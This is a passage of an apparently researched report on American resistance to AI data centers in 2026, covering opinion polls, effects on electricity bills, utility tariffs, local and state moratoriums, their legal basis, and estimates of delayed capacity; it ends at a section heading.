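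## Why do households and customers resist, and what does it cost builders?

Neighbors and electricity customers who oppose a data center put pressure on councils, regulators and utilities, which can refuse the project or charge it more. People who decline to use AI reduce the revenue that pays for the computers. Most Americans opposed a data center in their area in 2026, but AI companies' sales kept growing fast. Fully compensating households for higher electricity bills would probably add about 1% to builders' costs, so opposition is expensive mainly when it leads to a refusal or a long delay.

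### How many people object

Seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area in March 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant there. Reuters (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* give results from similar questions later in the year:

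| Poll | Dates in 2026 | People asked | Question | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | US adults | "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" | 71% | 27% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | June | 4,531 Americans | A data center in their community | 57% | 14% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in their area | 61% | 14% |
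| Rasmussen Reports | November 15–17 | 1,045 likely voters | A proposal for a data center in their community | 57% | 35% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the answer choices. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction, and 25% did. Gallup offered only degrees of support and opposition, which pushes undecided people to choose a side.

Polls that repeat the same question are better evidence of a trend. Annenberg had found only 49% opposed in the spring, and Rasmussen had found 52% in July. People's expectations of AI barely moved between Annenberg's two surveys, so the change seems to be in attitudes toward data centers rather than toward AI.

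Concern about electricity bills has also grown. In a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults, conducted from July 20 to August 9, half said data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38% in January (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*).

Part of that increase may reflect greater awareness. In January, a quarter of adults had heard nothing about data centers, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 185* (2026), so Pew did not ask them whether data centers were "mostly good or bad" for energy costs. Of those asked, 50% already said "mostly bad".

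### What an objection predicts

Worry about electricity bills is a weak guide to who opposes a data center. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans from November 2025. People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than those who expected higher prices. About half of that gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for views on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor.

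Gallup's results fit this. Opposition was 26 points higher among people who worried about the environment than among those who didn't, but only 8 points higher among people who worried about the cost and availability of energy. A developer who promises to protect electricity bills may still face opposition over noise, traffic and the loss of farmland. But bills may matter more now than when YouGov ran its survey, because the public was then almost evenly divided on data centers.

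Opposing a local project is also different from wanting construction to stop everywhere. In August, YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) found that 51% thought new data centers were bad for the country. In *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a survey of 2,202 registered voters by the advocacy group ARI, respondents preferred clear rules to a halt on all new construction by 57% to 23%, although the question made the rules sound attractive by mentioning protection against higher bills.

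Opposition carries over into voting. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) identified 42 local ballot questions on data centers in November 2026, and the restrictive side won every one. But these votes probably took place where opposition was already strong.

Whether a particular project will go ahead is much harder to predict from protests. Miklian compared 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement with 788 other projects. Builders had started 16% of the 110 and 47% of the others. But most of the 110 were less than a year old, and adjusting for announcement date and size shrank the gap to 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 16.8 points fewer starts to 2 points more, so the true effect could be zero.

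The restrictions didn't look more effective where residents had organized protests. Builders had started 17 of the 71 projects in counties with recorded opposition before the restriction, but only one of the 39 in counties without it. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something to organize against, but a pause on new applications may then come too late to cover that project.

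### How a data center changes other people's bills

A new data center can raise or lower its neighbors' electricity prices, depending on whether it pays more or less than the cost of serving it. For a utility that charges customers its costs, the effect is:

Change in others' price = (cost of serving the data center − what it pays) / electricity sold to others

Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year to its existing customers and a data center will buy another 1 billion. If the data center pays 12 cents per kWh and costs 10 cents to serve, the extra 2 cents help pay for power lines the utility already owns, and everyone else's price falls by 0.2 cents per kWh. If the utility has to build expensive plants and lines, serving the data center might cost 20 cents per kWh. At the same 12-cent rate, everyone else would pay 0.8 cents more.

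A data center can also raise the wholesale price of electricity for all buyers. An increase of half a cent would cost the other customers $50 million a year, even if the data center paid the full market price for its own electricity.

Some grid operators also hold capacity auctions, in which they pay power plants to be available in a future year. The price rises when the operator expects demand to grow faster than supply. Because the auctions take place in advance, customers can pay for capacity to serve data centers that nobody has built.

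Households may also pay for new transmission lines. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted $4.3 billion in grid connections for data centers in the territory of PJM, the eastern and midwestern grid operator. More than 95% of that cost was charged to all customers, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

### Have bills gone up?

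The strongest evidence that data centers lower bills comes from Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* They studied American states from 2015 to 2024 and concluded that doubling data-center capacity reduced household electricity prices by about 3.5%, though their coefficient implies a fall of about 2.4% for an exact doubling.

A simple comparison between states could mislead, because developers look for places with cheap electricity. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of each state's highways in a 1947 interstate plan to help predict where companies built data centers. The plan is useful because fiber-optic cables tend to follow those highways, data centers tend to follow the cables, and the planned routes don't depend on recent electricity prices.

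The method works only if the highways don't affect electricity prices in some other way, after allowing for population and economic output. It also can't control for every lasting difference between states. A more conventional comparison within states found almost no effect. Two of the three economists work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund. The study is good evidence that data centers didn't generally raise household electricity prices in that decade, but weaker evidence that data centers lowered prices by any particular amount.

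Recent figures from PJM look very different. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), from PJM's independent watchdog, attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the July 2026 capacity auction to data centers, and $29.4 billion over four auctions. Utility Dive (2026) reports that these capacity costs made up 9% of PJM's wholesale power price from January through July, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour. A household using 10,500 kWh a year would pay about $110 more a year if its supplier passed on the full cost.

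Much of this money pays for demand that may never appear. Of the $6.5 billion that the watchdog attributed to data centers in the previous auction, about $6.2 billion was for data centers that hadn't been built yet, according to Utility Dive. The watchdog also found that speculative forecasts raised capacity prices by 61%, while existing and committed data centers raised them by only 4%, according to *Watchdog* (2026) from the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members buy a lot of electricity.

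*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen in Texas if companies built all 371 announced projects, with a total load of 38.9 GW by 2030. In this scenario, about two-thirds of the extra cost to households comes from higher wholesale prices and the rest from transmission charges.

| Texas scenario | Increase in household price per kWh |
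|---|---|
| Main case | 1.64 cents |
| Main case under five different years' weather | 1.28–2.26 cents |
| New gas plants allowed beside data centers | 0.92 cents |
| Data centers left out when sharing transmission costs | 1.87 cents |

A household using 1,000 kWh in a summer month would pay $16.40 more in the main case. Companies almost certainly won't build every announced project, but even a quarter of the planned load would cause 60% of the rise in wholesale prices.

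These findings are compatible. Watten and colleagues studied a decade in which the country added 21.3 GW of data-center capacity, while Zhou and colleagues model adding almost twice that to one state by 2030. Watten and colleagues also warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*, cites studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. Higher household bills now look more likely than lower ones wherever demand is growing faster than utilities can add supply.

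### Large-load tariffs and AEP Ohio's queue

Utilities increasingly put very large customers on special terms called large-load tariffs. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) explains that these tariffs are generally designed to make new customers pay more of the delivery costs they cause and commit to payments for about as long as the equipment will last. Otherwise, a utility could build a substation for a data center that closes early or never opens, and the utility's other customers would have to cover the cost.

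One of the best-known examples comes from AEP Ohio, which serves the growing cluster of data centers around Columbus. Ohio's utility commission approved the terms in July 2025. A new data center larger than 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the power it requested, even if it uses less. The commitment lasts up to 12 years, including up to four years to build up to full load. The owner must also show that it is financially sound and pay a fee if it cancels.

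Under these terms, a 200 MW campus would have to pay for at least 170 MW, even if it used only 100 MW. The computers on a campus of this size draw 167 MW. Epoch AI's cost model implies a total cost of about $1.4 billion a year for that much computing, including $100 million for electricity. The minimum charge would therefore be at most about $84 million a year, or 6% of the total cost, and less if the rule didn't apply to every part of the bill. A company that has bought $5.6 billion of chips will want to run them nearly all the time, so the minimum should rarely add to its bill.

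The tariff is much harder on a developer with $2 million at stake and no tenant. Signing could commit that developer to more than $650 million over the eight years after the campus reaches its full load. Before the tariff, such a developer could ask several utilities for power at little cost and wait to see which offered the best terms.

After the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio's queue of data-center requests fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW. Most of the missing 17 GW would probably never have been built. The original queue was larger than all the data-center capacity that Watten and colleagues counted as added nationwide in ten years. The tariff's minimum payment also costs a busy data center almost nothing, so it shouldn't drive away a project with a tenant and financing.

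Some of the withdrawn projects may still have been real. A small developer might have had a good site but too little money to meet the utility's requirements, and others may have moved their plans to a different utility's territory. The size of the queue doesn't show how many such projects there were. Counting the withdrawn requests that already had land, local permission and a tenant would give a much better estimate of lost investment.

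Removing speculative requests can help serious builders, because the utility has fewer projects to study and can plan lines for customers who are likely to connect. The resulting lower demand forecasts could also reduce capacity prices, even if just as many data centers are built.

Regulators may extend such terms. The June 2026 federal orders to regional grid operators apply to loads above 50 MW, according to *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (2026). A bill in the House of Representatives would have states consider a cost standard for customers above 100 MW. Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to take data centers out of the main capacity auction and buy power for them separately, so that their demand no longer raises the price for other customers.

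Seven technology companies also signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March 2026, but Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments aren't enough. Voters seem to agree. In a poll by the Rainey Center, a policy group, 61% wanted Congress to make the pledge binding and 15% considered the voluntary version sufficient.

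### What it would cost to satisfy people

Compensating households would cost little compared with AI equipment. Texas has around 11 million households. If each used 14,000 kWh a year, Zhou and colleagues' main estimate implies that their combined bills would rise by about $2.5 billion a year. Spread across 38.9 GW of data centers, that is $65 million per gigawatt, or just under 1% of the $8.5 billion a year that a gigawatt costs in Epoch AI's model. These figures probably overstate the yearly cost of compensation, because the estimate covers only May through October, when demand is highest.

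The investment formula implies that builders would want about 1% fewer campuses if they paid the full amount. Compensating businesses as well might triple the cost, but the reduction would still be only 3% to 4%. The industry could therefore afford to solve the political problem of electricity bills.

Building gas plants beside data centers nearly halves the increase in household electricity prices in the Texas model, but it also brings air pollution closer to the neighbors. In Memphis, residents feared that turbines at xAI's data center would worsen air quality, and the civil rights organization NAACP sued the company. Gas turbines are also in short supply, so a developer that has to supply its own power may wait years for them.

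Builders could cheaply address many complaints about local life with quieter cooling, more trees and a greater distance from homes. Direct payments could also be affordable. Paying $10,000 to each of 2,000 nearby households would raise the cost of the hypothetical $8.2 billion campus by about 0.25%.

A company can often win concessions from local officials by threatening to build elsewhere, because the officials want its taxes and investment. Miklian points out that this threat has little effect on residents who want the project gone. Even a very profitable developer may have nothing to offer that these residents would accept, and if they persuade the council to refuse the project, the developer loses the site.

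### People who decline to use AI

Opposition to data centers is almost unrelated to AI use. Annenberg found that 64% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month opposed a local data center, compared with 60% of those who used it most. Many opponents evidently want AI but would prefer that the data centers be built somewhere else.

About a fifth of Annenberg's respondents said they hadn't used AI in the past month. More than half of these non-users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Some non-users may avoid AI on principle. Others may have no use for it, and people who find AI useful are probably more likely to think well of it. The survey doesn't separate these explanations.

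Widespread refusal by customers would hurt builders more than higher electricity charges would. In Wachter and Wachter's model, if the same equipment earned 10% less because customers stayed away, the optimal stock of capital would fall by about 15%, several times the effect of compensating every electricity customer in Texas.

AI companies' sales show no sign that customers are refusing AI on a scale that would stop the boom. Anthropic's yearly sales rate grew more than fivefold in six months, to over $47 billion in May 2026. But such rapid growth could hide a substantial loss. If objections to AI had cost Anthropic a tenth of its potential sales, the rate would have been $52 billion without them, and an outsider looking at the total would hardly notice the difference.

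A boycott of one company needn't reduce demand for data centers. Customers who leave ChatGPT for a rival still need computing power, which the rival has to rent or build. OpenAI's missed sales goal in late 2026 is therefore poor evidence that people are refusing to use AI, since the company could have lost customers to competitors or set the goal too high.

Construction falls only when people or businesses use less AI overall. Sales totals and opinion polls are weak evidence of how often that happens. Records of why customers cancel would be more useful, especially if they showed whether those customers switched to another AI service or stopped using AI.

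## What have governments restricted?

Since 2025, hundreds of American towns, cities and counties have paused data-center construction, typically for about a year. New York and Oregon have stopped issuing some state permits, and Texas did the same for about eight weeks in the autumn of 2026. Permanent bans are rare, and most of the measures affect only projects that still need an approval, so a developer with every permit can usually keep building.

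### The legal tools

The mildest restriction is a permit condition, because a developer who accepts it can still build. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits for one project, along with hiring and wage targets, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). That would add less than 0.2% to the cost of the hypothetical $8.2 billion campus. Projects that already have permits generally keep their original terms.

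A refusal to rezone land stops one project on one site. In July 2026, supervisors in Prince William County, Virginia, unanimously rejected a planning change for a data-center campus of nearly 2,000 acres (WTOP News, *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*, 2026).

Where zoning allows data centers "by right", an owner whose plans meet the code can build without a vote, so officials cannot refuse the project. Prince William County's board ended by-right approval in September (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*). Neighboring Loudoun County had already done so, but projects that began under old rules are often "grandfathered", meaning they can still use those rules. Loudoun's board considered ending that protection for 23 projects, then postponed the vote (Fitzgerald and Yurrita 2026, *Loudoun County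 delays vote on proposal*).

A moratorium temporarily stops projects of a given kind in one locality, and its reach depends on which approvals it covers. Edmond, Oklahoma, will not accept rezoning or building-permit applications for data centers until June 30, 2027, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. A developer there who has rezoned land but has no building permit cannot build yet, but could go ahead if the moratorium covered only rezoning. Charlotte, North Carolina, exempted existing projects from the 150-day moratorium it adopted in June.

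A state permit freeze stops projects even in counties that want them. But it doesn't affect projects that don't need the frozen permit, and it usually doesn't affect those that already have it.

A permanent ban blocks new data centers in a locality until officials change the law again, though zoning changes normally don't affect existing buildings. Route Fifty cites a National League of Cities tracker that lists only three permanent bans, in Monterey Park, California; St. Charles, Missouri; and Marshall County, Indiana. Marshall County's ban may not be permanent, since another survey lists it as a two-year pause that began in February 2025.

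States can also withdraw tax breaks, which doesn't prohibit construction but can cost builders more than most permit conditions. Maine's governor signed a bill in 2026 that bars data centers from business tax incentives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*. New York's governor wants to repeal the sales tax exemption for very large data centers.

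If a state charged 8% sales tax on the hypothetical campus's $5.6 billion of computing equipment, the owner would pay about $450 million, and would owe the tax again whenever it replaced the chips. If every state charged this tax, the illustrative company would want about 9% fewer campuses. A data center that is already running could owe the tax on its next set of chips unless lawmakers exempted it, so its existing permits would protect it less from this tax than from a moratorium.

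### A typical moratorium

*Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), the most detailed survey of these pauses, found 222 moratoriums across 30 states by April 2026. About 207 covered data centers, and the rest covered only other projects, such as solar farms or battery storage. Ohio had 35, Michigan 34 and Georgia 24. Among the 154 texts that gave a length in numbers, the median was 365 days.

A one-year pause would reduce the hypothetical campus's value by about $3.3 million if it began just after the land purchase and by about $43 million if it began after the developer had signed its grid contracts.

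Moratoriums are often poorly drafted. Bommarito reviewed 348 texts and found that 59% didn't define what they prohibited and 77% contained no exemptions. Those without exemptions can be less strict than they look, because state law may protect projects that the local text doesn't mention. North Carolina exempts projects with outstanding building permits, and Indiana forbids localities from applying a moratorium to applications they have already received.

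The most common reason for a data-center moratorium is a gap in the zoning code. A code written decades ago may not specify whether a building full of servers counts as a warehouse, an office or a factory, or it may not limit the building's noise. About 64% of the texts Bommarito reviewed state an intention to study the issue during the pause.

Mason, Michigan, ended a 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks, once it had created a new zoning district for technology businesses. DeKalb County, Georgia, began a 100-day pause in July 2025 and has extended it several times. Howell Township, Michigan, imposed a six-month moratorium after a developer proposed a $1 billion campus backed by Meta, and the developer later withdrew its rezoning request. The pause may have contributed to that decision, but Bommarito doesn't establish the cause.

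### Where the power to pause comes from

American states have a general authority, called the police power, to protect public health, safety and welfare. They delegate some of this power to local governments, and a local moratorium is valid only if the state has delegated enough of it to allow one. In about 31 states, courts apply some version of Dillon's Rule, under which a locality has only the powers that the state has granted or clearly implied. Under home rule, the opposite principle, a locality may act unless the state forbids it. Many states use home rule for cities and Dillon's Rule for townships or counties.

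Thirteen states have laws that expressly authorize and regulate moratoriums, by Bommarito's count, and five more have related provisions. California allows a moratorium to last 45 days at first and two years in total, and four-fifths of the council must agree. Rhode Island allows 120 days and one extension of 90. Michigan has no such law, and none of its appellate courts has upheld a moratorium longer than six months. Many of the state's 34 moratoriums could therefore be vulnerable in court.

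Landowners can also argue that a pause takes their property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. In the main case, *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), a planning agency had stopped development near Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a land-use plan. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking. Courts instead weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. The majority also wanted judges to be especially skeptical of pauses longer than a year. A locality that does no planning during its moratorium weakens its defense.

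Virginia and Pennsylvania don't allow local moratoriums. Virginia's Supreme Court struck down a Fairfax County freeze on development filings in 1975, because state law gave the county no power to impose one. Bommarito notes that Loudoun County publicly concluded that it couldn't lawfully adopt a blanket moratorium on data centers.

Loudoun, the world's largest data-center market, adopted a pause anyway on November 17, 2026. Cornfield (2026), in *Loudoun County, U.S. Data Center Capital, Pauses New Data Center Projects*, reports that supervisors voted to delay approvals for data centers and electrical substations for 12 months. Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, reports a 10-month pause on applications. Whether the pause covers approvals or applications could matter in court, because the 1975 ruling concerned a refusal to accept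 filings. The county might find it easier to defend slower decisions on projects that already need the board's consent.

### Why counts range from 76 to nearly 500

The National League of Cities' tracker lists 76 local governments that have attempted a moratorium or ban, a few of them unsuccessfully. The tracker is clearly incomplete, because a Georgia Tech count cited by Route Fifty found almost 40 approved moratoriums in Georgia alone. In October, Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) reported that nearly 500 localities had passed a moratorium or ban.

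Bommarito's count of 222 falls between those figures partly because of its date. Localities adopted 59 of the moratoriums in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. At the 2026 pace, the total would have reached about 390 by early October. Faster adoption after April or a more thorough search could explain the rest of the gap.

Bommarito's inventory includes some moratoriums that officials had only proposed, while Denver7 counts only those that passed. A count of every moratorium ever adopted overstates how many are in force, since many of those adopted in 2025 have expired.

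None of these figures measures lost construction. Boise, Idaho, had no applications to build a "mega data center" when it adopted a moratorium on them on November 10. Its moratorium counts the same in these totals as one in a county with five large projects under review.

### What the states have done

| Place | What officials paused | Start in 2026 | Planned end | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
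| Maine | Data centers above 20 MW | Never took effect | November 2027 | Governor vetoed the bill |
| New York | State environmental permits for data centers able to draw 50 MW or more | July 14 | After a study expected to take about a year | In force |
| Texas | Grid connections for data centers | August 3 | After an audit | Audit report due December 10 |
| Texas | Environmental permits for data centers | September 21 | After the grid operator's review | Permits resumed in November |
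| Oregon | Air and water-discharge permits for data centers | October 9 | July 1, 2027 | In force |

**Maine** came close to adopting the first statewide moratorium. The legislature passed LD 307, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24. Mills supported a pause and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, according to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. Five days later, the House voted 72–65 to override the veto, about 20 votes short of the required two-thirds (Budion 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*).

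**New York** then became the first state with such a pause. On June 4, its legislature passed a bill for a one-year moratorium, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would cover data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued an executive order with a 50 MW threshold.

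Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) sets out the order's limits. The order covers only discretionary permits from the state's environmental agency, so a project that needs only local approvals can proceed. Projects whose state applications were complete before July 14 can also proceed. The order also exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. Hochul expects the environmental study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

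The stricter bill is still pending. On December 3, as it was on its way to Hochul for a decision, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that many upstate residents and environmental groups wanted her to sign it. A 30 MW data center is exempt from the current pause but could be covered by the bill's lower threshold if it becomes law.

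**Texas** froze two kinds of approval. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection and paused connection approvals until the audit was finished. Some developers could have avoided that wait by building their own gas plants, which need air permits. But on September 21, Abbott told the state environmental agency to stop approving permits for data-center projects, which blocked that option.

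The freeze was hard to enforce at first. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a reprint from The Texas Tribune, reports that advocacy groups noticed in October that the agency was still approving some construction permits. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications.

Abbott lost the election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Ten days later, Abbott's office told the environmental agency that the grid operator, ERCOT, had finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities. The agency then resumed its normal reviews. The announcement did not lift the separate pause on grid connections. ERCOT had received answers from 93% of 465 projects and plans to report its findings on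 December 10, and state electricity regulators will discuss them a week later.

Hinojosa takes office in January and could stop approvals again. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Hinojosa pledged during the campaign to impose an "immediate moratorium" until lawmakers put protections in place. The legislature meets from January 12 to May 31, so a new pause could last more than four months, or seven if it continued until new laws took effect in late summer. Developers therefore have good reason to obtain environmental permits before Hinojosa takes office.

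**Oregon** stopped new data centers on state land, then extended its freeze to air and water-discharge permits in October, according to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026). Oregon's freeze has a fixed end date, unlike the pauses in New York and Texas, so developers can plan around it more easily.

### What voters decided

Americans voted directly on data centers in 2026. Greenwood cites Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, which counted at least 50 local measures in 13 states, 41 of them scheduled for the November 3 general election. By November 4, voters had decided 47 measures, and the side favoring tighter control had won 46, either by passing new restrictions or by defeating proposals that would have encouraged construction. Miklian, who counted separately, found no losses for that side in November, so the one exception probably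 came from an earlier vote.

Local officials kept tightening the rules after the election. Edmond extended its moratorium 5–0 on November 9, and Boise adopted its own the next day. Support for a long pause was weaker in Memphis. In October, its city council rejected an 18-month moratorium in a 6–6 vote, then passed a 135-day version 7–5.

Candidates for governor in major data-center states also favored restrictions. Barkin and colleagues examined 20 nominees in ten states with large construction plans for 2028. Nine wanted a pause on new construction and the other 11 wanted stricter conditions, with about an even split in each party. Developers in those states can therefore expect tougher terms under either party. Conditions would be much easier for them to handle than a pause, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change a cooling system but can do little if the state stops issuing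 permits.

### A national pause or a national override

In December 2025, more than 230 organizations joined a campaign led by the environmental group Food & Water Watch for a national moratorium. Congress had not enacted one by early December 2026.

Congress hasn't overridden local moratoriums. The federal government has no general police power, and states and localities mainly control zoning. President Trump has urged mayors and governors to welcome data centers, but the decisions are still theirs.

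State legislatures have more direct power over localities. In 2025, West Virginia passed the first state law barring local limits on data centers. The law also exempts state-certified projects from local zoning, noise rules and building permits, though they must still follow the state building code. Under such a law, a developer needs to persuade state officials but may be able to build despite a county board's opposition.

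A 2026 Georgia bill would have temporarily prohibited new data centers across the state, but New York was the first to impose a statewide pause. Bommarito counted more than 400 data-center bills in the 50 states during 2025 and 2026, including some that would authorize local moratoriums and others that would prohibit them.

### The arguments for and against pausing

Officials who support pauses say they need time to write rules before approving projects that will last for decades. By May 2026, developers in New York had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centers, with more than 8 GW of that requested in 2025. Kelles, a state legislator, argues in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response* that reviewing projects separately could miss their combined effect on water, air quality and the grid, and that a study of cumulative impacts would give officials a stronger basis for later decisions.

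Governor Hochul also wants to settle who pays for the power data centers use. She has said that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, a press release on WebWire, describes plans to make data centers pay more for power or supply their own, and to help towns negotiate local benefits. Officials have the most leverage before they issue a permit, so the case for pausing permits while these terms are settled is strongest where a state has many large applications and few rules.

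A pause can also keep applicants from rushing to file before a county's stricter rules take effect. The Supreme Court raised a related concern in *Tahoe-Sierra*, warning that governments might make hasty decisions if they had to pay compensation for every temporary pause.

Opponents of pausing applications, including Brookings, answer that a pause doesn't produce better rules. A state can keep issuing permits while requiring data centers to pay for their power lines or limit their noise. During a pause, careful developers wait as long as careless ones and can't learn what requirements they will eventually have to meet.

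Some evidence supports this objection. More than a third of the texts in Bommarito's survey include no stated intention to study anything. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month moratorium in August, but its council was still sending draft rules back for more work in November. In Texas, the environmental agency resumed permitting after an eight-week pause that gave developers' neighbors no new protection. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants tighter control, complained that the agency had not published the findings on community impacts or explained how it would use them.

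Business groups worry most about broad or open-ended measures. Maine's Chamber of Commerce asked Mills to veto LD 307. Cuddy & Feder's *New York’s First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* predicts that the New York legislature's bill would have discouraged investment in all kinds of digital infrastructure. But the law firm finds Hochul's narrower order more sensible because it offers a path to eventual approval. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Route Fifty that local communities are best placed to weigh the costs and benefits. Her argument against a statewide pause applies equally to a state law that takes the decision away from counties.

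Careful drafting could reduce the cost of a moratorium. Bommarito recommends a fixed expiry date, a schedule for writing the new rules, exemptions for projects that already have permits, and an automatic end if the rules are ready early.

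## How much capacity has actually been held up?

Local moratoriums had probably delayed about 2 GW of American data-center capacity by October 2026, which is small compared with the roughly 38 GW due to open in 2027. People also cite much larger figures, including $130 billion of projects disrupted in one quarter and half the capacity planned for 2026. Some of those figures include projects that were never likely to go ahead, and others include delays unrelated to opposition. Construction planned for 2028 is more exposed to delay, because most of it hasn't started.

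Forecasters often don't specify whether they mean IT load or total load, so comparisons between them are rough.

### Disrupted projects, counted in dollars

The best-known figures come from Data Center Watch, a project run by the company 10a Labs to track local opposition. According to its *Q1 2026* report, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion from January through March. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the second-quarter figures as 45 projects and $68 billion.

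The public summary for the first quarter doesn't define "blocked" or "delayed", or split the $130 billion between them. Data Center Watch sells the project-level data separately. The split matters because a delay usually costs much less than a refusal. If a county board put off its vote on a $5 billion campus by two months, the full $5 billion might count as delayed, though the developer would have lost little. Headlines often drop the distinction. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026), for example, uses "blocked" for the whole second-quarter total.

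The totals also don't rise steadily. Data Center Watch counted $156 billion for all of 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). Data Center Watch put disruption in the second quarter of that year at $98 billion. The figure for the same quarter of 2026 was about 30% lower, even though Fortune (2026) reported in June that the number of active opposition groups had more than doubled, from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833. A few very large campuses can dominate a quarter's total. Adding quarters together could also count a project twice if it stayed on hold.

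*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports Relae's narrower count, which covers only cancellations that followed community pushback. Relae found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, worth $64 billion, compared with seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. A denial is much clearer evidence than a withdrawal that opposition stopped a project, since a developer facing protests may also lack a tenant or a power connection.

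Dollar totals are hard to convert into capacity. A finished campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt of total load at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, so $130 billion would pay for 3.2 GW. But a developer may announce only the cost of the buildings and power works, about $13 billion per gigawatt, in which case the same $130 billion represents 10 GW. Relae's $64 billion could likewise represent 1.6 to 4.9 GW.

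### Checking one project at a time

The research firm SemiAnalysis examines which projects still need an approval that a moratorium has blocked. In September, it found roughly 20 GW of planned capacity in areas with local restrictions but expected only 1.5 GW to be delayed, according to Barkin and colleagues. By October, it expected delays to about 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, with all the delayed capacity in three projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* notes that the October figure leaves out the Texas freeze on environmental permits.

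Many moratoriums have little effect because they cover places where little construction was planned. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) found no data centers and only early-stage proposals in four Indiana counties with moratoriums. Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide pause, had less than 5 MW planned. This helps explain why more than 300 local moratoriums cover only 21 GW.

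Most projects in that 21 GW avoid delay for other reasons. Some developers already have the approval in question or are exempt from the pause. Others won't need the approval until the pause has ended. For example, if a county stops issuing building permits until June 2027, a developer who plans to apply that September loses no time.

The last group may still be delayed, because councils can extend a moratorium until it overlaps with a project's timetable. DeKalb County, Georgia, has extended its moratorium several times. SemiAnalysis' estimate also rose by about half in a month, although from a low level.

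An audit of moratoriums also leaves out projects stopped in other ways, such as by a lawsuit or by a refusal like Prince William County's rejection of a 2,000-acre campus in July. Data Center Watch counts local opposition more broadly, so its large total and SemiAnalysis' small one could both be correct.

Neither figure measures how long the delays last. A good measure of the loss is the capacity held up multiplied by the time lost, in gigawatt-years. If the three projects in the October audit each opened six months late, the loss would be about 1.2 gigawatt-years. A two-year delay would make it 4.6.

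### The claim that half of 2026's capacity would be late

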